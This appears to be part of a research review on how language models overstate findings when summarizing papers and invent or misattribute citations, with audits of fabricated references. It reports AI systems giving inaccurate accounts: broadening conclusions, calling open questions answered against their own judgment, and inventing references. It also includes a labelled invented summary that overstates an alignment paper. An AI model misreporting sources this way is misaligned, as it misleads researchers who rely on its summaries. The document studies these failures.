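Much alignment writing is also missing from the collections that these tools search. OpenScholar's main collection holds academic papers, and its web search covers only academic sites. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a paper on how developers might argue that an AI system is safe, cites a Medium article, a post on the Alignment Research Center's blog and at least two Alignment Forum posts. A tool restricted to academic papers could score well on a benchmark that ignores such sources and still miss some of the work that this paper builds on.

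The field's terms change as well. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes alignment as a changing and expanding idea, and notes that recent work divides it into instruction alignment and value alignment. A fixed set of questions keeps the vocabulary of the year in which experts wrote it. Ai2 also says that Paper Finder handles requests badly when people do not know the right words, which is often true of newcomers to alignment. The experts who write benchmark questions know these words, so their questions may be easier for a search tool than a newcomer's.

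Citation checks work best when the source reports a measurement. Many alignment posts argue without data, and a checker would probably accept the sentence "Advanced AI will deceive its trainers" if the cited essay argues that it will. A careful writer would attribute the claim to the essay and add that other researchers disagree. Both versions would score as fully supported on citation recall and citation precision, although the first presents a contested opinion as fact.

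Experts would also find it harder to agree on rubrics. The correlation of 0.60 came from computer science questions, many of which have fairly settled answers. If the question were whether a model could hide its goals during training, one researcher might treat as essential an essay that another considers mistaken. Test builders could ask experts on each side to list the points they consider essential, then score an answer on whether it covers both lists.

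Writing 100 questions with answers, at 56 minutes each, would take about 93 hours, less than the roughly 140 hours that the Shallow Review team spent on its entries. Grading would take longer than the five minutes per answer spent for OpenScholar if the experts opened the cited posts and papers, but five minutes was not enough to detect invented references.

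## Controlled tests of summaries that overstate findings

When an answer draws on many papers, an overstated claim may come from the search, the sources or the writing. Researchers can study the writing alone by giving a model one text and comparing its summary with the original. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) did this with ten language models and 4,900 summaries. The texts came from medicine and general science, and none were about alignment.

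### The texts, the models and the coding

Peters and Chin-Yee took 25 abstracts from each of eight journals, counting back from December 2023. Four were medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and four were general science journals, such as *Nature*. The researchers also took 100 full articles on clinical studies, each of which an expert had already summarized for other experts in NEJM Journal Watch.

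The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 the researchers added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles.

Two coders then looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a conclusion.

| Change | In the original | In the summary |
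|---|---|---|
| From a specific group to a whole category | Two weekly doses of dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease |
| From past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats | Drinking it "does not significantly increase" them |
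| From description to advice | The results support a Mediterranean diet for people who already have heart disease | Doctors and patients should consider the diet |

Linguists use the term "generic" for a statement about a whole category with no number or quantifier, such as "Children like sweets," which could mean some, most or all children. Models turned a quantified finding into a generic more often than they made either of the other changes. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn that generics can lead to overgeneralization, especially when audiences interpret them differently.

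The coders marked a text as "generalized" if its conclusions contained at least one of these forms, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How often the models broadened a conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee's main count compares the summaries with the originals:

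net rate = (generalized summaries − generalized originals) / number of texts

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalized. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 restricted abstracts and narrowed 3 generalized ones, so 65 of its summaries were generalized, a net increase of 45 percentage points.

The researchers tried three prompts. One simply asked for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table gives the net rates for the medical abstracts.

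| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31% | | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | | |
| Claude 2 | −1% | | |

The paper's best-known figure, that models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, covers only the three worst models in the table. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, says chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but leaves out that this rate comes from one model, given one prompt, on medical abstracts. The study also didn't check whether the broader conclusions were false.

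### Comparison with human summaries

For the full articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with the human-written summaries in Journal Watch. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the human ones to contain such conclusions.

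That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which is easy to misread. The odds of an event with probability *p* are:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

If 30% of the human summaries were generalized, the odds would be 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, or a probability of 68%. The models would then overgeneralize a little more than twice as often, not five times. The same applies to the paper's finding that LLaMA 3.3 was 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalize. In the raw counts for the simple prompt, the number of generalized texts rose from 20 to 89.

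The human authors also set a high standard, because they were specialists writing for other specialists and had less reason to exaggerate than university press offices do. Peters and Chin-Yee left Claude models out of this comparison, although Claude had done best on the abstracts.

### Asking for accuracy

Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The interval is wide, so the true effect could be small or quite large. The step-by-step prompt had no significant overall effect.

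DeepSeek's net rate rose by 41 percentage points under the accuracy prompt, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 7. Healthcare in Europe quoted Peters as saying that people may expect a more reliable summary if they ask ChatGPT to avoid inaccuracies, but "our findings prove the opposite". The findings support this for the ChatGPT version tested, but only with this one wording. Asking a model to keep the sample size and the past tense might work better than a general request for accuracy, but the researchers did not test this.

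### What the coding can miss

The coders looked at the form of a conclusion, but a summary can overstate a finding without changing its form. Suppose a summary of the invented paper by Ilves and Okonjo reads, "The detector caught four in five flattering answers." The coders would call this restricted because it uses the past tense, gives a number and recommends nothing. But it omits that the tests covered only single English questions put to two small models.

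The coding can also count a reasonable change as an error. A person who asks about coffee usually wants to know what coffee does now, and the evidence may justify a present-tense answer. In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be justified and useful, but they hold that a person who asks only for a summary should get conclusions as narrow as the original's.

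The yes-or-no coding also has a ceiling. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 were already generalized, 20 of them medical and 88 from the 100 general science abstracts. The coding could therefore record broadening in at most 12 of the general science abstracts, however badly a model exaggerated the rest. Alignment abstracts are often written the same way. Anthropic's paper on automated alignment researchers, for example, states in its abstract that the best methods "significantly reduce the targeted alignment failures". Coders would mark the original as generalized, so the method would detect few of the errors in a summary of such a paper.

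Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the net rate. Claude 2's net rate was about zero on the full set of abstracts because it broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13.

### Newer models

Newer models tended to do worse. LLaMA's net rate on the medical abstracts rose from 31% to 69% between versions 2 and 3.3, with the same prompt and settings. The rise from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o is harder to interpret because the researchers set the older model's randomness themselves but used the newer one through its website, where the setting was unknown. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception to the trend, with a lower rate than GPT-4 Turbo.

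Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because none of its versions' summaries differed significantly from the abstracts. But a moderate difference can easily fail to reach significance in a sample of 100 abstracts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 conclusions and narrowed only 2. Its net rate of broadening was higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which was higher than Claude 2's.

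All ten models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on models from 2026. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence, testing a related error on current systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at the Conference on Language Modeling and hid the papers that answered them. He or she first asked each system in the ordinary way whether anyone had studied the question, and later required a plain yes or no.

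Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Usually it acknowledged that a question was open but described earlier work as having mostly answered it.

Part of the problem was that the systems exaggerated what their cited papers had covered. In one case, the question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol cited a paper as making the general idea hard to present as new, but that paper had tested other privacy settings and used far more of each person's history.

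Zyskind graded such claims from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (the paper answers the question). A claim counted as wrong if the system implied a grade of 3 or 4 but a check of the paper gave 2 or less. On the 40 questions, 34 of 43 such claims were wrong.

Zyskind also compared 22 models that had read the same papers. More capable models judged the questions more accurately, but they also had a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers (a correlation of 0.81 between capability and the gap).

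This is not a replication, because Zyskind asked whether research was new, not for summaries. AI models also labelled the ordinary answers. But the papers were about language models, so they are much closer to alignment writing than clinical trials are. The results give no reason to expect that better models will stop overstating findings on their own.

### Why models might drop conditions

Peters and Chin-Yee propose several causes, all of them untested.

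One possible reason models overstate findings is that developers train them with human ratings. People may prefer confident, widely useful answers to careful ones, which would teach a model to leave out the conditions on a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier studies in which this training made models overconfident or less likely to hedge. They also reason that a model still in development should overgeneralize less. ChatGPT-4.5, then a "research preview", did overgeneralize less, but it differed from the other models in many ways. A direct test would have the same model summarize the same abstracts before and after this training.

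A simple preference for confident answers explains only part of Zyskind's results. It would explain why the systems overstated what earlier papers had done, but not why they were vaguer about whether a question was open than their own judgments warranted.

The training data could also be responsible. Scientists often overgeneralize in their own papers, and popular science writing leaves out conditions to be easier to read, so a model trained on both could learn to do the same. To test this, researchers would need to compare models trained on different texts. Alternatively, models might overgeneralize because they lose some earlier skills when developers train them for new purposes, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

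The need to shorten a text must account for some missing details, but it does not explain everything. Journal Watch's human-written summaries also condensed whole articles without a significant rise in generalized conclusions, and changing "did not" to "does not" saves no space.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may work somewhat like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant. They note that this hasn't been tested, and warn against treating models as if they had human minds.

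### An alignment paper with many conditions

The paper on automated alignment researchers, mentioned earlier for its "librarian" agents, shows how much a summary of alignment work can lose. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported that agents running on Claude had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behavior in other models. A later version, titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

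The abstract changed too. The phrase "while preserving general capability" became "while largely preserving" it, and the human researchers' methods became "one-shot methods". The paper doesn't explain the changes, but each makes a claim narrower. Anyone who saved the first version or a summary of it still has the broader claims.

Several conditions limit the main result:

- Public benchmarks already existed for all ten failures, which include deception and sycophancy. Chen and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.
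- In the main experiments, the agents worked on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.
- The best methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.
- The human comparison involved 28 researchers, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas.
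- For each failure, the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores makes it look better than it is.

The condition about capability is the easiest to miss. The researchers rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test of general ability fell entirely below the original model's. According to an appendix by Chen and colleagues, a model's score could therefore drop by roughly 11 to 13 points before failing the check. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

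Each drop was within its margin of error. But if training had no real effect, and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of ten falls would be:

P = (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

The ten tests used only five different models, so they were not fully independent. Even with only five independent results, the probability of seeing this pattern by chance would be about 3%, so some real loss is likely. Yet Anthropic's short summary of the work states that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities". The summary keeps the warning that the human researchers could not revise their ideas and adds that the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, but it omits the decline in an ability the researchers did measure.

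Now suppose a model wrote this invented summary:

> Anthropic has shown that AI agents do alignment research better than human experts. Working without human guidance, they fixed ten alignment failures, including deception, and the models lost none of their abilities.

| Words in the invented summary | What a reader would wrongly believe | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| "do alignment research better than human experts" | Agents are better at the work in general | The agents' best methods beat ideas that 28 researchers could not revise, on seven failures |
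| "without human guidance" | People played no part | People chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules. Starting from a researcher's idea did not improve the agents' results |
| "fixed ten alignment failures" | The problems are gone | The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score |
| "the models" | Products such as Claude are now safer | The main experiments used small open models |
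| "lost none of their abilities" | The fixes cost nothing | Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases |

The word "fixed" hides the most. The researchers measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The geometric mean of the results across several sycophancy benchmarks was 26%. If a model began at 0.50 on one benchmark, closing 26% of the gap to 1.0 would raise its score to 0.63, so it would still often be sycophantic.

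Summarizing the agents' work as limited to small models would also be too narrow, because in a separate early study Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model reached 65% on the researchers' alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released version.

The invented summary could mislead a research group into handing over work that agents cannot yet do safely. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues consider their task safer because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works. A reader would not know that the claim depends on such benchmarks if the summary left out the words "well-characterized".

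### What might keep the conditions in

Lowering the temperature has the most direct evidence. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing each next word. If the model gives each possible word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the probability of choosing that word at temperature *T* is:

P(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose a model scores "was" at 2.0 and "is" at 1.5, and must choose between them. At a temperature of 0.7, it would choose "is" about 33% of the time. A summary with five such independent choices would contain at least one unwanted "is" 86% of the time. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the word with the highest score, so it would write "was".

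In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. But if a model gives "is" a higher probability than "was", it will write "is" every time at a temperature of 0. Many chat products don't let users change the temperature, so lowering it is mostly an option for people who use a model through its API.

Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense, but they did not test this. The instruction would probably lower the rates of overstatement they measure, since their coding counts tense. It would not restore conditions that a summary leaves out, as the past-tense summary of Ilves and Okonjo's detector shows.

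Another approach is to have the model quote the sentence that limits the finding, which a reader could check by searching for it in the paper. For Ilves and Okonjo, that would be the line in the methods section about the test questions and the models. In the automated-researchers paper, the limitations section warns that the methods "may harm unmeasured capabilities", but the measured drop in instruction-following is in an appendix, so a model that quoted only from the limitations section would leave out the drop.

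No one seems to have measured whether quoting a paper helps summaries keep the conditions on its findings. A related pilot study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), tested prompts that gave models more complex instructions or repeated technical information from the text. It scored each summary by how closely its words and meaning matched a reference text, which is a poor way to detect a lost condition. Suppose the reference is "The detector caught four in five flattering answers to single questions in English." The summary "The detector caught four in five flattering answers" drops the conditions and contains 8 of the reference's 13 words. "The detector caught one in five flattering answers to single questions in English" contains 12, so it would score higher on word overlap despite getting the result wrong.

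A form with fixed fields makes an omission visible. For the automated-researchers paper, a completed form might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Agents on Claude Opus 4.8, training open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters |
| Setting | Ten failures with public benchmarks, about 30 minutes of training per method |
| Sample | Roughly 150 scored methods per failure, and 30 ideas from 28 researchers |
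| Result | Closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score |
| Cost | Lower instruction-following scores in all ten cases |
| Not tested | Failures without benchmarks, and whether the gains last through further training |

The fields for cost and untested conditions matter here because a form with only the model, setting and sample would have had no place to record the drop in ability.

Zyskind tested a different kind of template, in which the model first gives its own yes-or-no judgment, then lists what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on its separate check of that paper. With this template, the share of Astra's answers that plainly called an open question open rose from 8% to 95%. When all six systems read the same papers, the average rose from 52% to 92%. Asking the models just to begin with their judgment raised the average only to 63%, because they still described the earlier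 work as before. When other AI models read the corrected answers and decided whether to pursue the research, the results were mixed, so a clearer answer may not always change what a reader does.

Fixed fields suit experiments better than they suit much alignment writing. A forum post arguing that advanced AI would hide its goals has no sample, and a model told to fill in every field might invent one. An empty field may have led to the invented critique in the Shallow Review. A form for alignment writing should allow "none" as an answer and include a field for an argument's assumptions.

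Checking the claims afterwards also looks promising. When Zyskind had the systems compare their wrong claims about the 40 questions with the cited papers, using the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34. In a larger set of constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. The systems may have seen more of each paper during the check than when they first answered, so the original errors could have come from reading too little or from careless writing. In either case, a reader can copy one claim from a summary into a new conversation, attach the paper and ask whether the paper supports it.

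## Audits of fabricated and misattributed citations

Fabricated citations prevent readers from checking claims against their sources. Auditors have recently found that preprints, medical journals and the proceedings of leading AI conferences contain growing numbers of references to works that don't exist. Almost all of this evidence concerns science in general, and the evidence on alignment writing is limited to individual cases.

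### Why a model invents references

References follow a strict pattern of names, year, title, venue and page numbers. A language model processes millions of them in training and learns the pattern well, but the details of any one paper may appear only a few times. When a user asks for a source, the model can fill every position with plausible words without having learned the right ones. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that training to predict likely text favors plausibility over accuracy.

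*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces hallucinations to pretraining, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text. It compares inventing a fact to misclassifying a false statement as true. A model that cannot tell whether "Flattery at Scale" is a real title has no basis for avoiding it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that a false statement can become more probable than the true one when the true fact is rare or appears in inconsistent forms. Both conditions probably apply to citations of forum posts. One author may cite a LessWrong post under a username, another under the writer's real name, and a third only by link.

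Later training and testing can then teach the model to guess. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with even a 5% chance of being right does better on average by guessing. If each wrong answer costs *c* points and *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score from guessing is:

expected score = *p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being correct is above 75%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends changing the scoring of mainstream tests to reward models for expressing appropriate uncertainty.

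*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports tests of ten commercial models, which invented references only when prompts asked for sources. Their 3,030 replies to prompts that did not ask for sources contained no formal citations.

The OpenScholar tests showed that giving the model real passages to cite removes most of this problem, but authors can also copy false references from earlier papers. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), Ansari traced one invented reference in a NeurIPS paper to the first version of an earlier preprint. Ansari suggests that a model learned the error from the preprint and repeated it. However, both papers present a method called NFL-BA, so the simpler explanation is that the researchers reused their own reference list.

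### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, from the preprint sites bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences), and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. The check had three steps:

1. Software looked for each title in two large research catalogs, allowing for small differences in spelling. It matched 95.1% of the references.
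2. GPT-4o-mini removed references to non-academic works and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. After another search, 1.54% of the references still had no match.
3. The software looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. It accepted a title if Google Scholar listed the work itself or showed at least three mentions of it elsewhere.

Some references that failed all three steps were real works in obscure venues. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how many references had no match before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and counted only the increase since then:

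invented references = all references × (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before)

The full calculation also adjusts for the venues that papers cite. If the unmatched rate was 0.30% before ChatGPT and 0.69% now, the method would attribute the increase of 0.39 percentage points to invention. About 57% of the unmatched references would then be inventions, but the method could not identify which ones. To test their estimates, Zhao and colleagues had eight students search the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the results broadly agreed with the estimates.

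| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Invented references that month | Earlier publications of the last author, compared with similar papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 62% fewer |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 63% fewer |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 73% fewer |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 27% fewer |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for the whole of 2025. Their data end in August, so the total depends on an exponential curve they fitted to project the remaining months. It may also count a reference twice if a paper appeared on bioRxiv and then in a journal. But the audit left out the 18% of references that gave no title, and it accepted any reference with a real title even if its authors were false. The researchers consider the total a lower bound.

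The rates were much higher in the social sciences and computer science than in other fields. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation between subfields unexplained. Together, this correlation and the timing of the increase are good evidence that language models drive much of it, but they do not show where any single reference came from.

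Small teams and authors with few earlier papers had the highest rates of invented references. Less experienced authors know less of the literature, so they may be slower to notice a title that doesn't exist. Most of the increase came from papers with only a few invented references among many real ones, so readers cannot avoid the problem by rejecting papers that look careless throughout.

When an invented reference named a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. A famous name is therefore weak evidence that a reference is genuine.

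Existing checks caught few of these errors. arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in the papers they rejected as in those they accepted, but an estimated 79% of the invented references still reached the site. About 85% of the invented references in a set of bioRxiv preprints also got past journal editors and reviewers into the published versions.

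### The audit of medical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second large audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central's open-access collection. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

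CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how Topaz's team checked references using identifiers, the numbers that link a reference to a database record. Software compared each record with the title and other details given in the citing paper. If they disagreed, it searched four databases for the title. It classified the reference as an error if the title appeared under another identifier, and as fabricated if the title appeared in none of the databases. The software could check 97.1 million of some 126 million references, and it found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers.

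Most of these papers had one or two fabricated references, but one cancer paper had 18 among the 30 that the team could check. Review articles were 57% more likely than other papers to contain fabricated references, which matters because many readers start with reviews. The team's explanations include careless use of language models, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell manuscripts. Practical Neurology notes that the audit could not determine the cause.

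These results differ from those of Zhao and colleagues for the same archive. Near the end of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 1 in 7,600 was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.27%, or about 1 in 370, is about 20 times higher.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Topaz's team examined only references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper may not have, so they could have missed many fabrications. Zhao and colleagues included references without one, but their method would also count titles as invented if they went unmatched for some other new reason. Both teams found that the problem grew quickly from 2024, but its size in medical journals remains uncertain by an order of magnitude.

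### Invented references at AI conferences

Many alignment papers appear at AI conferences, so audits of these venues are more relevant than medical ones. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Of these, 154 were from EMNLP 2025, 3.7% of that conference's papers.

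Sakai and colleagues extracted about 740,000 references and kept those that mentioned arXiv or the ACL conferences. Software compared each title with the titles in several databases:

similarity = 1 − *d* / length of the longer title

Here *d* is the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other. A person checked any reference that scored below 0.9 against every known title. For example, the invented title "Detecting Flattery in Two Small Chat Models" has 43 characters. Writing "Ten" instead of "Two" would give a score of 0.95, and writing "Large" instead of "Small" would give 0.88, so a person would check only the second reference.

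The people who checked the candidates counted a reference as invented if they could find no such work, or if at least two main details, such as the title and authors, were wrong. This definition includes some altered references.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, reported similar errors at NeurIPS. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and listed 100 invented references. They give the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53, but according to Ansari their table covers 53, about 1% of those scanned. The company has a commercial interest in showing that conferences need its checker, but it published each reference with the reason for rejecting it, so anyone can check the list. One research team has already supplied the correct reference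 and attributed the false one to a mistake in generating the entry.

Ansari judged that 66 of the 100 references had no overlap with any real work and that 27 mixed real and false details. In 29 cases, the reference also had a working identifier that led to a different paper. A reviewer who only clicked the link would see a real paper and might assume the reference was correct. Ansari worked alone from GPTZero's list, so this is a more detailed description of the same evidence, not a second audit.

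Two of the references, both in one paper on linear transformers, concern interpretability, a large part of alignment research. One gives *Distill* as the publisher of a 2022 article called "Transformer circuits" by Chris Olah and others. The other credits a non-existent title on induction heads to a "Nanda", probably the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Both fit the wider pattern of invented references that name well-known people.

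Conference organizers have begun checking citations themselves. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the ACL 2026 organizers found references to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks.

These audits also distinguish altered references from invented ones in different ways. A check of titles alone would have counted the three false titles in the Shallow Review as invented references, but it would have accepted a reference with a correct title and false authors.

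### Why rare errors produce so many false alarms

A checker that is wrong about only 0.1% of sound references may seem accurate enough to count fabrications automatically. Topaz's team checked 97.1 million references, so such a checker would wrongly flag about 97,100 of them. Even if it also caught all 4,046 fabrications, its precision would be:

precision = 4,046 / (4,046 + 97,100) ≈ 4%

About 24 of every 25 flags would be false. At five minutes per flag, sorting them would take one person about 8,400 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

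Topaz's team reports a precision of 91%, so about 364 of the 4,046 references it flagged as fabricated may be real. To reach that precision, the software could wrongly flag only about four real references in a million. Its filters removed flags that had an innocent explanation, but each filter could also remove fabricated references. The team did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many fabrications the software missed. Counts that auditors confirm one by one are also conservative, because they can miss fabrications.

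Sakai and colleagues had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, and people confirmed an invented reference in only 295 of them. But the chance that a paper was at fault rose steeply with the number of flags:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
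| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |

Scanning errors tend to spoil isolated references, so several failures in one paper are much stronger evidence than a single failure. A conference could start with the 77 papers that had at least four flags, but it would miss the 236 of 295 affected papers that had fewer.

Some of the false alarms come from faults in the records or in the software. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examines 5,514 citations in surveys of AI research, 939 of which had failed automatic checks. Of those 939, 78.5% were apparently parsing errors, 16.4% had broken links, and 5.1%, or about 48, seemed not to exist. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues searched by hand for 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and removed those with a credible publication record. They confirmed 3 fabricated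 references in papers from the field's 2025 Technical Symposium and 17 in papers from the 2026 one. In another set of 828 mismatches, the most common cause, found in 229 cases, was an error in the publisher's database that did not appear in the printed paper.

### What detection tools can do

Badalova and Mayr tested five research tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, dead identifiers and invented titles.

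| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr attribute these errors to misread PDF files, incomplete databases and inconsistent formatting. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, and some tools would do better with cleaner input.

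The test also had a far higher share of bad references than an ordinary paper does. If RefChecker checked 10,000 references, with invented ones as common as estimated for arXiv and the same error rates as in this test, it would catch 38 of the 39 invented references and wrongly flag about 5,050 sound ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

The same tool could still help an individual author check a paper before submission. It would raise about 25 flags on a list of 50 references, and an author who has read the papers could clear most of them quickly. At that rate, a conference with 20,000 submissions would get around half a million flags, so it would need a much more precise tool or a rule for which papers to examine first.

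GPTZero claims to catch 99 of 100 flawed citations but acknowledges a higher rate of false positives, because its software flags anything it cannot find online. According to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), it flagged 9,000 of 700,000 citations (1.3%) in submissions to ICLR 2026 for manual checking. Because of the false positives, this percentage does not measure the share of invented references.

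Readers can also check references by comparing several models' answers. In the tests of ten commercial models, 16.5% of all references were accurate, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models gave independently. Two models are less likely to invent the same false title than to reproduce the same real one. However, models are most likely to agree on famous papers, so this filter would remove many real but obscure works. It could also let through a false reference that the models had all learned from published papers.

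Databases are becoming less reliable for checking that a cited work exists. Google Scholar lists some works only because they appear in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries with no real publication behind them. A title that appears there with a "citation" label and no link might therefore be a fabricated reference that someone has already copied, so it is safer to open the work itself.

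### Real papers cited for the wrong claims

The auditors compared only bibliographic details, so the checks described so far would all miss a misattributed citation, such as one that cites Ilves and Okonjo's paper for the claim that larger models flatter more.

Zhao and colleagues believe that this error is more common than invention and harder to detect, but they did not measure it. Nor did the other auditors. A large-scale count would require several steps that an existence check does not need:

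1. Find the exact claim that the citation is meant to support, which may be only half of a sentence.
2. Get the full text of the cited work, which may be behind a paywall.
3. Find the passages that bear on the claim, including any conditions stated elsewhere in the paper.
4. Decide whether they support the claim fully, partly or not at all.

Experts can disagree about whether a work supports a claim, but the work either exists or does not. Researchers have begun to build tests that separate these two questions. *MuninAI* (2026) describes one example, CiteTracer, a framework that distinguishes checking existence from checking support. CiteAudit, another recent benchmark, contains 6,475 real and 2,967 fabricated citations. It helps measure how well a system detects fabrications but does not test support.

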